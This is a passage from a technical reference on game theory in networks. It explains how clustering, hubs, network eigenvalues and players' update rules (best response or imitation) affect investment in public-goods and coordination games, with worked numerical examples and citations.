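Later theoretical work suggests that the advantage of clustering is less general than the ring implies. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018), players occasionally adopt a behaviour when only one neighbour has adopted it. Even if this is rare, random long-distance links can make the behaviour spread faster, because it can start in new parts of the network while still spreading slowly through the old ones. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*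 (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2025) compares clustered and random networks under many assumptions about how people respond to their neighbours. In most cases, behaviour spreads at least as far in random networks, even when additional adopting neighbours have a strong effect.

### Clusters can also keep investment out

On the same ring, investment cannot spread from a block of adjacent players if k is 3, because the next player along has only two neighbours in the block, however long it is. Everyone investing is still an equilibrium, but reaching it requires a different starting pattern. Any three adjacent players who do not invest can remain non-investors even if everyone else invests, because each has the other two as neighbours and therefore has at most two investing neighbours.

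Morris studied this kind of resistance in *Contagion* (2000), using games where players respond to the proportion of their neighbours who have adopted a behaviour. As Jackson and Yariv summarise the result in their 2011 review, a behaviour cannot spread to everyone if the players who have not yet adopted it include a group whose members each have such a large proportion of their neighbours inside the group that adoption by outsiders will not lead any of them to change first.

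This property is closely related to the k-core. Langtry and colleagues show that the two are equivalent once each link's strength is adjusted for the number of investing neighbours a player needs. The same group can therefore sustain investment or prevent it, depending on whether its members already invest.

In the seven-player network above, for example, A, B, C and D can keep investing when everyone else has stopped. But if those four start out not investing and we make E, F and G invest, the four still won't invest. Each needs three investing neighbours, but A, B and C have only one each and D has none.

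### Would more clustering have raised investment in the simulations?

Some of the players that Yu and colleagues simulated don't need any neighbours to invest before they invest themselves, so investment can start without an outside push. This removes one possible advantage of clustering. To estimate any remaining advantage, we can compare two extremes, a large random network and separate cliques of five, in which everyone has four neighbours.

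Let F(n) be the probability that a player is willing to invest when n neighbours invest. In the random network, the smallest equilibrium depends on z, the probability that a player's neighbour invests even if the player does not. z equals the average of F(n), where n is the number of the neighbour's three other neighbours who invest, each with probability z. For the largest equilibrium, we assume that the player does invest, so we replace F(n) with F(n + 1). In a clique of five, we can calculate both equilibria exactly by considering every combination of willing and unwilling players.

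| Share of investors, smallest to largest equilibrium | Large random network | Cliques of five |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 2 | 8–14% | 8–15% |
| α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 55–60% | 48–59% |
| α = 0.9, β = 2 | 93% | 89–93% |

Complete clustering raises the share slightly at the low value of α, and only in the largest equilibrium. At the other values, it leaves the share about the same or lowers it. Clustering can lower the share because investment cannot spread into a clique from outside. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, a quarter of players are willing to invest first, so the chance that a clique of five contains no such player is 0.75⁵, or 24%. In the smallest equilibrium, nobody in those cliques invests. In a random network, investment could reach those players from elsewhere.

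These figures make it unlikely that clustering caused the rise in investment that Yu and colleagues report for complements. Their small-world networks differed only slightly in clustering, while in the comparison above clustering rises from almost zero to one. A more plausible cause is an increase in the number of links, which raised investment in the earlier mean-field calculation without any clustering.

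## What changes when players choose how much to invest?

When players choose how much to invest instead of whether to invest, the share of investors and the total investment can move in opposite directions. If neighbours affect one another only weakly, everyone invests something. Hubs then raise the total whether investments are substitutes or complements, and clustering makes no difference if everyone has the same number of neighbours. Under stronger substitution, some players stop investing. A hub tends to stop early, while clustering can keep more players investing, though each invests less.

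### The linear model

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, study players who can invest any amount x from zero upwards. A farmer curious about a new seed, for example, can plant many trial plots or few, and can also learn from the neighbours' plots. The payoff is

b(x + neighbours' total) − c·x,

where b rises with diminishing returns. Each player therefore wants a certain amount in the neighbourhood, the point at which one more unit is worth exactly c. If we measure investment in units of that amount, a player whose neighbours supply 0.3 adds 0.7, and a player whose neighbours supply 1 or more adds nothing.

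Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, let a neighbour's unit replace only a fraction δ of one's own. A player then invests

x = 1 − δ × (neighbours' total),

or nothing if that is negative. δ runs from 0, where neighbours have no effect, to 1, where a neighbour's plot is as useful as one's own.

The best-shot equilibria remain equilibria when δ = 1. The members of any maximal independent set can invest 1 each while everyone else free-rides. There may also be other equilibria. In a clique of five, any division of one unit among the players is an equilibrium, so the share of players who invest can be anything from 20% to 100% while total investment stays at 1.

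A negative δ gives complements, because players then invest more when their neighbours do. The payoff has to change as well, since a negative δ in the formula above would make neighbours' investment harmful. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, use a quadratic payoff, which in its simplest form is

x − x²/2 − δ·x × (neighbours' total).

When δ is negative, the last term is a benefit. Every player would invest 1 even if nobody else did, so there is no equilibrium in which nobody invests. Since everyone always invests, hubs and clusters can affect only how much each player invests.

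### Why clustering drops out

Suppose everyone has d neighbours and invests the same amount. Then x = 1 − δdx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + δd).

With four neighbours each, players invest 0.71 when δ = 0.1 and 1.67 when δ = −0.1. The formula does not include clustering, so a network of separate cliques and a random network with the same degrees have the same equilibrium. In the best-shot game, by contrast, 20% of players in the cliques and 33% of players in the random network invested.

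If everyone starts by investing 1 and investments are substitutes, each neighbour's unit lowers a player's investment by δ. The player's own neighbours respond to that reduction by investing δ² more, and so on. The size of the effect after k steps depends on the number of k-step walks, which are routes along the links that may visit the same player more than once. If everyone has d neighbours, d^k such walks start from each player. A triangle brings some of these walks back to the player where they started, but it does not change how many there are.

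Unlike in the best-shot game, each extra unit a neighbour invests reduces what a player invests, until the player invests nothing.

Clustering can also have no effect on investment when degrees are unequal. If all players with a given degree have the same mix of neighbours' degrees, that mix determines what they invest, however many triangles there are. In other cases, rearranging links to create triangles may alter total investment by changing the degrees of players' neighbours.

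### Hubs raise the total under both types of incentive

In a star with five outer players and δ = 0.1, the centre invests y = 1 − 0.5x and each outer player invests x = 1 − 0.1y. The centre therefore invests 0.526 and each outer player invests 0.947, for a total of 5.26. Six players in a line also have five links, but they invest slightly less in total. The first row of the table uses the equal-degree formula with the same mean degree, 5/3.

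| Total investment by six players | Substitutes, δ = 0.1 | Complements, δ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-degree formula | 5.14 | 7.20 |
| Line | 5.15 | 7.22 |
| Star | 5.26 | 7.37 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. More generally, unequal degrees raise the total whenever everyone invests and δ is close enough to zero. We can prove this with a score like the one used earlier to show that yes-or-no games have an equilibrium. Bramoullé and colleagues calculate the score by adding x − x²/2 for each player, where x is that player's investment, and subtracting δ times the product of the two players' investments for each link. If the others' investments stay fixed, a player's best reply is the investment that maximizes the score.

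When δ is close enough to zero, the score is a concave function, shaped like a dome, and the equilibrium is at its single peak. The score there is exactly half the total investment, because each player's x + δ × (neighbours' total) equals 1. Multiplying each player's equation by that player's x and adding the results shows that the squares and the link terms together cancel half of the total.

Now let n players with mean degree m all invest 1/(1 + δm) instead. The network has nm/2 links, so the score of this pattern is

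½ × n/(1 + δm).

The peak can't be lower than that, so the equilibrium total is at least n/(1 + δm), the value given by the equal-degree formula. If degrees are unequal, equal investments are not an equilibrium, and the total is strictly higher.

The sign of δ does not matter because the first effect of unequal degrees comes from two-step walks, which add δ² each to the total. The number of these walks is the sum of the squared degrees, which is 30 in the star and 18 in the line. Under substitutes, the outer players' investments lead the centre to invest less, so the outer players invest more. Under complements, their investments lead the centre to invest more, which also makes them invest more.

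Yu and colleagues report a different pattern, in which hubs lower investment when investments are substitutes. However, they measure the share of players who invest, and in this model that share is 100% until someone stops investing.

### When hubs stop investing

Under substitutes, nobody invests more than 1, so a player with d neighbours can stop investing only if δd is at least 1. Hubs reach this threshold at a lower δ than other players. In the star, the centre stops at δ = 0.2 with five outer players and at δ = 0.01 with 100. On a line, where nobody has more than two neighbours, everyone invests at any δ below 0.5.

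At δ = 0.3, all six players on the line invest, for a total of 4.06. On the star, only the five outer players invest, but each invests 1, so the total is 5. Replacing the line with a star therefore lowers the share of players who invest from 100% to 83% but raises total investment by 23%.

Players can also split into investors and free-riders when everyone has the same number of neighbours. In a network of two groups of three players, where each player is linked to all three in the other group, everyone investing 1/(1 + 3δ) is an equilibrium. Suppose the first group raises its investments by 0.01 each and the second lowers them by 0.01. The first group's neighbours now invest 0.03 less in total, so each player in that group wants to invest 0.03δ more than in the equilibrium. If δ is above 1/3, this is more than the 0.01 they have already added, and the gap widens until the first group invests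 1 each and the second invests nothing.

Bramoullé and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if players who gradually adjust towards their best replies return to it after any small change. Stability depends on the eigenvalues of the network matrix, which has a 1 for every linked pair of players and a 0 for every other pair. A number λ is an eigenvalue if, for some pattern of positive or negative changes, the changes of each player's neighbours add up to λ times that player's own change. In the two-group example, the pattern of +0.01 and −0.01 has λ = −3.

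Suppose players' investments change in proportion to an eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix with eigenvalue λ. Each player's best reply then changes by −δλ times the player's own change. If λ is negative, this response reinforces the change, and it is larger than the change if δ|λ| is greater than 1. Changes that follow the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue are the easiest to amplify, so an equilibrium in which everyone invests is stable if the absolute value of that eigenvalue is below 1/δ and unstable if it is above.

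Under the same condition, the score has a single peak, so there is only one equilibrium. If everyone has the same degree, the condition is also necessary for uniqueness.

The lowest eigenvalue of a clique is −1. If one member raises their investment by 0.01 and another lowers theirs by 0.01, the first member's neighbours invest 0.01 less in total, the second's invest 0.01 more, and the total for everyone else's neighbours is unchanged. The equilibrium in which everyone invests is therefore stable at any δ below 1, however large the clique.

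For a star with L outer players, the lowest eigenvalue is −√L. This can be checked by changing the centre's investment by √L and each outer player's by −1. An outer player's only neighbour is the centre, which changes by √L, or −√L times the outer player's own change of −1. The centre's neighbours change by −L in total, which is −√L times the centre's own change of √L.

More generally, removing players from a network never makes its lowest eigenvalue more negative. So if a hub in any network has L neighbours who are not linked to one another, the network's lowest eigenvalue is −√L or lower. With 100 such neighbours, everyone investing can't be a stable equilibrium once δ is above 0.1. Hubs therefore mean that players can split into investors and free-riders at weaker substitution.

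The eigenvalue condition guarantees a unique equilibrium, but in that equilibrium some players may invest nothing. Preciado, Oh and Jadbabaie (2011) state in *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* that every player invests when the condition holds, but the star is a counterexample. With five outer players, the condition holds up to δ = 0.45, yet the centre stops investing at δ = 0.2. Bramoullé and colleagues show that the star has a unique equilibrium at every δ below 1, even where the condition fails.

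### Runaway investment under complements

When investments are complements, the highest eigenvalue matters instead. Ballester and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium if the highest eigenvalue times the size of δ is less than 1. Bramoullé and Kranton explain in *Games Played on Networks* that beyond that point, investments reinforce one another without limit and no equilibrium exists unless each player's investment has a maximum, such as 24 hours of work a day.

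If everyone has d neighbours, the highest eigenvalue is d, so clustering doesn't affect this limit either. In a star with L outer players, the highest eigenvalue is √L. With 100 outer players, investment has no equilibrium if δ is −0.1 or lower. On a line with the same number of links, the highest eigenvalue is below 2, so there is an equilibrium even at δ = −0.5. Hubs therefore allow runaway investment at weaker complementarity.

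Below the limit, Ballester and colleagues show that each player's investment is proportional to their Bonacich centrality. This measure counts the walks that start from a player and gives less weight to longer ones. In the star with five outer players and δ = −0.1, the centre invests 1.58 and each outer player 1.16.

Extra links raise total investment in this model. But Bramoullé and colleagues prove that under substitutes, extra links can only lower total investment in the equilibrium where it is highest. The total in that equilibrium is twice the score, and an extra link can only lower the score of any given pattern of investments. Extra links can therefore hide an increase caused by hubs.

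### Clustering keeps more players investing

The next table compares networks in which every player has three neighbours. The first two networks are examples from Bramoullé and colleagues. The last three columns give the share of investors and the average investment per player in the stable equilibria.

| Network | Clustering | Lowest eigenvalue | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
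| Two groups of three, all links between groups | 0 | −3 | 100%, 0.63 | 50%, 0.50 | 50%, 0.50 |
| Two triangles joined by three links | 1/3 | −2 | 100%, 0.63 | 100%, 0.45 | 50%, 0.35 |
| Clique of four | 1 | −1 | 100%, 0.63 | 100%, 0.45 | 100%, 0.29 |

At δ = 0.2, clustering makes no difference because every player in all three networks invests. At higher values of δ, the more clustered networks have at least as many investors, but they never have a higher average investment.

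The lowest eigenvalue tends to be large in magnitude when a network is nearly two-sided, meaning that most links run between two sets of players rather than within them. Changes in investment can then bounce back and forth between the sets. Triangles, which a fully two-sided network cannot contain, dampen this effect. In the two joined triangles, when one player invests more, two of the neighbours who respond are also neighbours of each other, so they share the adjustment instead of each making it in full.

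A short argument shows that no network with the same equal degrees can have a lower total than separate cliques. In any equilibrium, each player's own investment plus δ times the neighbours' total is at least 1. Add this up over all n players, each with d neighbours. Every unit of investment counts once for the player who makes it and δ times for each neighbour, so

total × (1 + δd) ≥ n.

Cliques have exactly the minimum total investment, n/(1 + δd), at every δ below 1. As δ approaches 1, the average investment approaches 1/(d + 1). This is also the lowest possible share of investors in the best-shot game, but here every member of a clique contributes a little.

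When substitution is strong, with δ above 1/√2 (about 0.71), every connected group of investors in a stable equilibrium is a clique, possibly with only one member. A connected group that is not a clique contains three players in a line whose ends are not linked. This line is a star with two outer players, so its lowest eigenvalue is −√2. The whole group's lowest eigenvalue must be at least as negative, which makes the equilibrium unstable for these values of δ.

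At δ = 1, sharing inside a clique is no longer stable either, because the members could divide the same total in other ways. Bervoets and Faure report that Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) found that an isolated equilibrium, one with no other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, is stable only if each player invests either the full amount or nothing. The investors must also form a maximal independent set in which every free-rider has at least two investing neighbours. Separate cliques cannot meet this condition, because each can contain only one investor. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) extends the all-or-nothing result to networks with one-way links.

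Bramoullé and colleagues apply their analysis to research by firms. Eight firms are split evenly between two towns, and the four in each town are linked in a ring. Each firm then gains one link. In one version, all the new links run between towns, which gives no clustering and a lowest eigenvalue of −3. In the other, two firms in each town gain a link to the other town and the remaining two link to each other, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and a lowest eigenvalue of about −2.24. When δ is between 1/3 and 0.45, only some of the firms do research in the first version, while all eight do some in the second. Every firm has three links in both versions, so neither hubs nor the number of links can explain the difference.

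### Linking the eigenvalue to triangles and degrees

For a large network, the full pattern of links may be unknown. Preciado and colleagues therefore estimate the lowest eigenvalue from local counts, such as the number of triangles. They start from the spectral moments, which are the averages of the eigenvalues' powers. The first moment is zero, the second, m₂, is the mean degree, and the third, m₃, is six times the number of triangles divided by the number of players.

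The first three moments are enough for a simple bound. Let a be the lowest eigenvalue. For any eigenvalue λ and any number t, the product (λ − a)(λ − t)² can't be negative. Averaging it over all eigenvalues gives

m₃ − (2t + a)m₂ − at² ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is smallest when t = −m₂/a. Substituting this value and multiplying by a, which is negative, gives m₂a² − m₃a − m₂² ≥ 0. Solving for a, we get

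a ≤ [m₃ − √(m₃² + 4m₂³)]/(2m₂).

If everyone has d neighbours and the clustering coefficient is C, then m₂ = d and m₃ = Cd(d − 1), so the bound becomes

a ≤ ½ × [C(d − 1) − √(C²(d − 1)² + 4d)].

For cliques, C = 1 and the square root equals d + 1, so the bound is −1, which is the exact eigenvalue. Without triangles, the bound is −√d. If every player has four neighbours and there is no clustering, the bound is −2, so the state in which everyone invests must be unstable when δ is above 0.5.

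More triangles make this bound less negative, but they don't guarantee stability. The lowest eigenvalue may be well below the bound, as in the two groups of three, where it is −3 and the bound is −1.73. A highly clustered network may also contain a small two-sided part that makes the equilibrium unstable.

The three-moment bound is also poor at detecting hubs. For a star with five outer players, it gives −1.29, while the true value is −2.24. Squared degrees, which are sensitive to hubs, first enter through the average fourth power:

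m₄ = (8 × four-player loops + 2 × sum of squared degrees − 2 × links)/players.

Preciado and colleagues' printed version of this formula mistakenly subtracts the number of links once instead of twice. A network with two players and one link has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so their average fourth power is 1. The network has no loops and its squared degrees add up to 2, so the corrected formula gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, while the printed one gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

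Preciado and colleagues also use the fifth moment, which depends on the number of five-player loops and on how much well-connected players tend to be in many triangles. With all five moments, their method gives the star's lowest eigenvalue exactly.

They report the necessary counts for a part of Facebook with 2,404 users and 22,786 friendships. The average squared degree is 1,318, compared with 359 if everyone had the mean degree of 19. The first three moments imply only that the lowest eigenvalue is −1.77 or lower. All five moments, with the fourth corrected, imply that it is −4.89 or lower, so everyone investing would be unstable if δ were above about 0.2. The printed error changes the fourth moment by only about 0.1%, so it hardly matters here.

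On 100 other samples from Facebook, Preciado and colleagues found that the five-moment bound correlated strongly with the true lowest eigenvalue, although the bound was fairly loose. Without the full network, we can therefore use these counts to show that an equilibrium is unstable, but not that it is stable.

### Encouraging a free-rider can lower the total

So far, all players have wanted the same amount of the good. In *Public Goods in Networks*, Bervoets and Makihara let players' needs differ, where a player's need is the amount they would invest alone. They study what happens when one player's need rises, and consider only the case where investments are substitutes.

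If players start with the same needs and links run both ways, raising an investor's needs increases the total, as long as no free-rider starts investing as a result. Raising a free-rider's needs enough that they invest lowers the total, as long as no investor stops.

In the star with five outer players and δ = 0.3, for example, each outer player invests 1. The centre receives the equivalent of 1.5 units from them, so it invests nothing. If the centre's needs rise from 1 to 1.6, it invests 0.18. Each outer player then cuts back by 0.3 times that amount, a total of 0.27 across the five. Total investment falls from 5 to 4.91, even though the share of players who invest rises from 83% to 100%.

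A subsidy that persuades a free-riding hub to contribute could therefore backfire, since so many neighbours would respond by contributing less. On this star, the subsidy would raise total investment only if δ were below 0.2, but the hub would then invest even without it. At exactly 0.2, the neighbours' cuts would cancel the hub's contribution. Bervoets and Makihara call a player in this position neutral, because a change in that player's needs can change individual investments without changing the total.

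When players differ from the start, their current choices no longer show who should receive a subsidy. In one six-player example, Bervoets and Makihara find that raising the needs of a player who already invests lowers total investment.

Differences between players can also overturn the result that extra links cannot raise the highest total under substitutes. In another example, players differ both in their needs and in how strongly they respond to their neighbours, and adding a weak link between two investors raises the total from 6 to 6.15.

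## Do the effects depend on how players revise their choices?

The effects do depend on how players revise their choices. Most of the results so far assume best response, but many evolutionary models assume imitation, in which players copy neighbours who earn more than they do. If players of the best-shot game imitate, a single initial free-rider is enough to end all investment on any connected network, whatever its hubs and clusters. In a different game, where players contribute to shared pots, imitation can let hubs spread investment among people who would each earn more by free-riding.

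### Rare mistakes on a star

Even under best response, small details affect which equilibrium players reach. The five-player star has two best-shot equilibria, one where only the hub invests and one where the four outer players do. Suppose a random player occasionally makes the wrong choice, and everyone then revises in random order until they are back in equilibrium.

If the hub is the only investor and stops by mistake, the outer players take over unless the hub is the first to revise, so the chance of a switch is 4/5. If an outer player starts investing by mistake, the hub stops if it revises before that player does, which has a chance of 1/2. The other outer players then have to invest too. Since the hub makes a fifth of the mistakes, the chance that a mistake leads to the other equilibrium is

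1/5 × 4/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 56%.

The equilibrium with four investors is much harder to leave. An outer player's mistake has no lasting effect, because the hub still has three investing neighbours. A switch happens only if the hub starts investing by mistake and all four outer players then revise before it does, so the chance that a mistake causes a switch is 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%. In the long run, the players therefore spend 56/60, or 93%, of their time in the equilibrium with four investors, and the average share of investors is 76%.

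The outcome also depends on which players are most likely to make mistakes. Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, cites a result by Boncinelli and Pin that if investors are the most error-prone, players end up in the equilibrium with the most investors.

### Best response on random and scale-free networks

Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014), in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, simulated both types of incentive on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks. Half the players invested at first, and a random tenth of all players revised their choices in each round. The scale-free networks had an exponent of 2.5, a smallest degree of 3 and, with 10,000 players, a largest degree of about 100.

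In the best-shot game, the share of investors was higher on scale-free networks than on Erdős–Rényi networks with the same number of links. Within each network, the share of players who invested fell gradually as degree rose, without the sharp threshold that Galeotti and colleagues predict for players who know only their own degree.

Cimini and colleagues use the mean-field equation from the section on hubs under substitutes, where a player with d neighbours invests with probability (1 − θ)^d. Solving it for their scale-free network, and for an Erdős–Rényi network with the same mean degree of about 6.5, shows where the difference comes from.

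| | Erdős–Rényi | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|
| Players with three or fewer neighbours | 11% | 39% |
| Investors among players with 3 neighbours | 50% | 50% |
| Investors among players with 10 neighbours | 10% | 10% |
| Investors among all players | 26% | 34% |

Players with the same degree behave almost identically in the two networks. The scale-free network has more investors because it has more players with few neighbours. Cimini and colleagues give the same explanation.

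The reported simulated shares are close to the mean-field predictions but slightly lower. But if players choose only once, in random order and starting from no investment, the share on this Erdős–Rényi network is 31%. Whenever the players in the simulation reached an equilibrium, the program flipped one player's choice and let everyone adjust again. The averages therefore cover a different selection of equilibria, which may explain the gap.

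Cimini and colleagues also varied which players the hubs were linked to. Investment in the best-shot game was higher when hubs were linked mainly to players with few neighbours, who could not rely on the hubs and had to invest themselves. It was lower when hubs were linked to one another, because players with few neighbours could then free-ride on each other.

The game for complements is a coordination game in which an investor earns αn − c, where n is the number of investing neighbours, and a non-investor earns nothing. A player therefore invests when n is greater than c/α. As the benefit α rose, investment jumped from zero to a high level on Erdős–Rényi networks but rose gradually on scale-free networks.

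We can estimate the difference for very large networks, where their scale-free recipe gives a mean degree of 9. Let h = c/α, let θ be the chance that a neighbour invests, and suppose that a player invests when their degree times θ is greater than h. With an exponent of 2.5 and a smallest degree of 3, the fraction of links that lead to players with more than K neighbours is √(3/K). Setting K = h/θ gives θ = 3/h if h is at least 3, and the share of all players who invest is then θ³.

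| Investing neighbours needed | Erdős–Rényi, mean degree 9 | Scale-free, mean degree 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (h = 3.5) | about 97% | about 63% |
| 10 (h = 9.5) | 0% | about 3% |

As in the earlier k-core calculations, hubs sustain some investment when the requirement is high but reduce it when the requirement is low. The initial level of investment matters less on the scale-free network than on an Erdős–Rényi network, where investment spreads only if the initial investors give the average player roughly h investing neighbours. In the equation for an infinitely large scale-free network, some investment survives however small the benefit is.

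### More equilibria do not mean more investors

In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) counted the equilibria of coordination and anti-coordination games on networks of 30 players with a mean degree of 4. Each player revises by best response. If a large enough proportion of their neighbours use an action, players choose it in the coordination games and avoid it in the anti-coordination games.

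More clustering reduced the number of equilibria in coordination games and increased it in anti-coordination games. More degree heterogeneity reduced the number in both types of game. Xia and colleagues explain the second result by noting that once the few hubs have chosen, most other players' choices follow.

Their clustering comparison is close to the games discussed here, even though its thresholds are proportions of neighbours. They start from a ring in which every player has four neighbours, and rewire the links without changing anyone's degree. The three thresholds they test, 26%, 37% and 49%, all amount to the same test, because each means at least two of four neighbours. A player invests in the coordination game if at least two neighbours do, and in the anti-coordination game if at most one does.

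This doesn't work for degree heterogeneity. At a threshold of 37%, a player with four neighbours responds once two of them invest, but a hub with 20 neighbours responds only once eight do. The results for hubs may therefore differ in a game where all players respond to the same number of investors.

In either case, the number of equilibria doesn't measure the share of players who invest. Suppose the 30 players form six separate cliques of five and follow the same rules.

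- In the anti-coordination game, exactly two players invest in each clique. There are ten ways to choose them, so the network has 10⁶, or one million, equilibria. In every one, the share of investors is 40%.
- In the coordination game, either everyone in a clique invests or nobody does. The network has only 2⁶, or 64, equilibria, but the share of investors ranges from 0% to 100%.

The simulations by Xia and colleagues are more informative about investment when they record which equilibria players reach from a random start. In coordination games with a threshold below one half, the most common outcome was for everyone to choose the action with the lower requirement. In anti-coordination games on very unequal networks, the most common outcome was for the hubs to choose one action and everyone else to choose the other.

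In coordination games, clustering also increased the number of times players switched before they settled, while degree heterogeneity reduced it. Both effects were reversed in anti-coordination games.

### How long does best response take?

A simulation that stops too early can give the wrong share of investors. Two rounds are enough in the best-shot game, but the simulation may need far more if players choose how much to invest.

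*Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* studies the linear model from the previous section, where each unit that a neighbour invests replaces δ units of one's own. One random player revises at a time, and a round contains as many revisions as there are players. Close to a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks in each round by a factor of about

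e^(−(1 − δ|λ|)),

where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network formed by the investors. The closer δ|λ| is to 1, the slower the players converge.

Clustering can therefore speed up convergence. In the three networks from the previous section, everyone has three neighbours, and everyone invests in equilibrium when δ is 0.3. At that value, reducing the distance from equilibrium to a thousandth of its initial size takes about 69 rounds on the two linked groups of three, which have no clustering, about 17 on the two joined triangles, and about 10 on the clique of four.

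The paper calls a second cause of delay a reshuffle. Suppose five players stand in a line, δ is 0.99, and the middle player isn't investing. In the pair on each side, both players' investments slowly approach 0.503. The middle player then receives the equivalent of 0.995 units, slightly less than the 1 unit that would justify free-riding, so that player eventually starts to invest. This leads the two adjacent players to stop. In the final equilibrium, the middle player and the two end players each invest 1. The share of investors falls from 80% to 60%, but total investment rises from about 2 to 3.

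In 10,000 simulations of a five-player line, about 21% converged slowly for this reason. In the paper's random networks of 100 players, long runs were less common on Barabási–Albert networks than on regular or Erdős–Rényi ones, especially when each new player formed few links. Star-like groups of players caused much of the remaining delay.

If investments are substitutes for some players and complements for others, players may never stop revising their choices. In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) let payoffs differ between players, so each player can change their choice at a different number of investing neighbours. An equilibrium always exists if no player who wants to match their neighbours is linked to one who wants to do the opposite. With both kinds present, large, sparse random networks almost surely have no equilibrium, and many links between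 the two kinds can make investment rise and fall in cycles. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' results for mixed populations, where the program often found only approximate equilibria.

### Copying better-paid neighbours

Best response requires players to work out what they would earn from each choice, whereas imitation requires them only to see what a neighbour did and earned. In the version of imitation that Cimini and colleagues simulate, a player picks a random neighbour and compares payoffs. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies that neighbour's choice with a probability proportional to the difference.

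In the best-shot game, any free-rider with an investing neighbour earns 1, and that neighbour earns 1 − c. Free-riders therefore never copy investors, but investors sometimes copy free-riders. On a connected network with at least one free-rider at the start, investment falls until nobody invests.

Cimini and colleagues found this decline on both types of network, and it followed the same mean-field curve on each. If investing costs c = ½, a tenth of players revise in each round and half of all players invest at first, that curve falls below 1% after about 92 rounds. The final state is not an equilibrium, since any player could gain 1 − c by investing, but players revise by copying others and no investor is left to copy.

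Mistakes can reverse the outcome. In Cimini's mean-field model, players have a probability ε of copying a neighbour who did not earn more than they did. If ε is greater than c, everyone ends up investing, which is not an equilibrium either.

Imitation can also undermine investment under complements. In a clique, everyone has the same number of investors in their neighbourhood, so a free-rider always earns c more than an investor. Suppose four members of a clique of five invest, with the convex payoffs from the first section. The free-rider earns 15 and each investor earns 15 − 6 = 9. Under best response, the free-rider would start investing and earn 31 − 6 = 25. If players imitate instead, the investors copy the free-rider one after another until all five earn nothing.

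The difference arises because best response depends only on the marginal benefit of investing, while imitation depends on each player's total payoff. Two games with the same marginal benefits, and so the same equilibria, can therefore have different outcomes under imitation.

In the coordination game that Cimini and colleagues simulate, non-investors earn nothing, so they have a reason to copy any investor who makes a profit. On Erdős–Rényi networks, imitation usually led to full investment or none, depending on α. On scale-free networks, only some players ended up investing, and these outcomes were not equilibria. The benefit needed to sustain investment also approached zero as the scale-free network grew, because the largest hubs have so many investing neighbours that they profit even when α is small, and other players then copy them.

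### Shared pots

Most work on imitation and public goods uses a different game. Each player has a pot to which they and their neighbours can contribute, so a player with d neighbours takes part in d + 1 games. The contributions to each pot are multiplied by a factor r and split equally among everyone who could contribute, whether or not they did.

This game differs from the one in the rest of this reference in two ways. First, benefits reach beyond direct neighbours, because two players who share a neighbour both belong to that neighbour's pot. Second, investments are neither substitutes nor complements, because a contribution of one unit to a pot with s members returns r/s to the contributor, however many others contribute. If r is less than s, a player always loses money by contributing.

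Models differ in how much a contributor pays. With a fixed cost per game, a contributor pays one unit into each pot, so hubs pay more in total. With a fixed cost per player, a contributor divides one unit among all their pots. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) finds that networks help contributors most when the cost is fixed per player.

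The five-player star shows why. Suppose r is 1.8, the hub and two of the outer players contribute, and the other two free-ride. The hub's pot includes all five players, and each outer player's pot includes only that player and the hub.

With a fixed cost per player, the hub puts 0.2 into each of five pots and a contributing outer player puts 0.5 into each of two. The hub's pot contains 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2 and pays each member 1.8 × 1.2/5 = 0.43. By the same method, each contributing outer player's pot pays its two members 0.63, and each free-rider's pot pays 0.18. The hub therefore earns

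0.43 + 2 × 0.63 + 2 × 0.18 − 1 = 1.05,

while a free-rider earns 0.43 + 0.18 = 0.61. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| | Hub (contributes) | Contributing outer player | Free-riding outer player | Result of copying better-paid neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per player | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.61 | everyone contributes |
| Fixed cost per game | 1.48 | 0.88 | 1.98 | nobody contributes |
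| Fixed cost per player, payoff divided by number of pots | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.31 | nobody contributes |

In the first row, the hub earns more than the free-riders. The hub is their only neighbour, so they copy it and contribute. With a fixed cost per game, the hub contributes five units instead of one and earns less than the free-riders. It eventually copies one of them and stops contributing, and the remaining contributors then copy the hub.

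Dividing payoffs by the number of pots has the same effect, because it removes the advantage hubs get from playing more games. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, note that dividing payoffs by degree can harm cooperation. They also describe a case where contributions spread from the least connected players instead of the hubs, when payoffs were divided by degree and an institution concentrated its fines on free-riders with few neighbours.

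The hub's advantage also disappears if the cost of taking part is high. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* argues that well-connected players succeed because of their connections and not because they play well. In the first row of the table, the hub has three more links than a free-rider and earns 0.44 more, so a cost of more than 0.15 per link would put the free-rider ahead.

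### Why hubs keep contributing

In the star, the outer players copy the hub whatever it does. With a fixed cost per player, if the hub free-rides while two outer players contribute, the hub earns 1.26 and the contributors each lose 0.19. The contributors then copy the hub and stop contributing, which reduces the hub's income to zero. If the hub contributes instead, its income rises from 1.05 to 2.31 as the outer players copy it.

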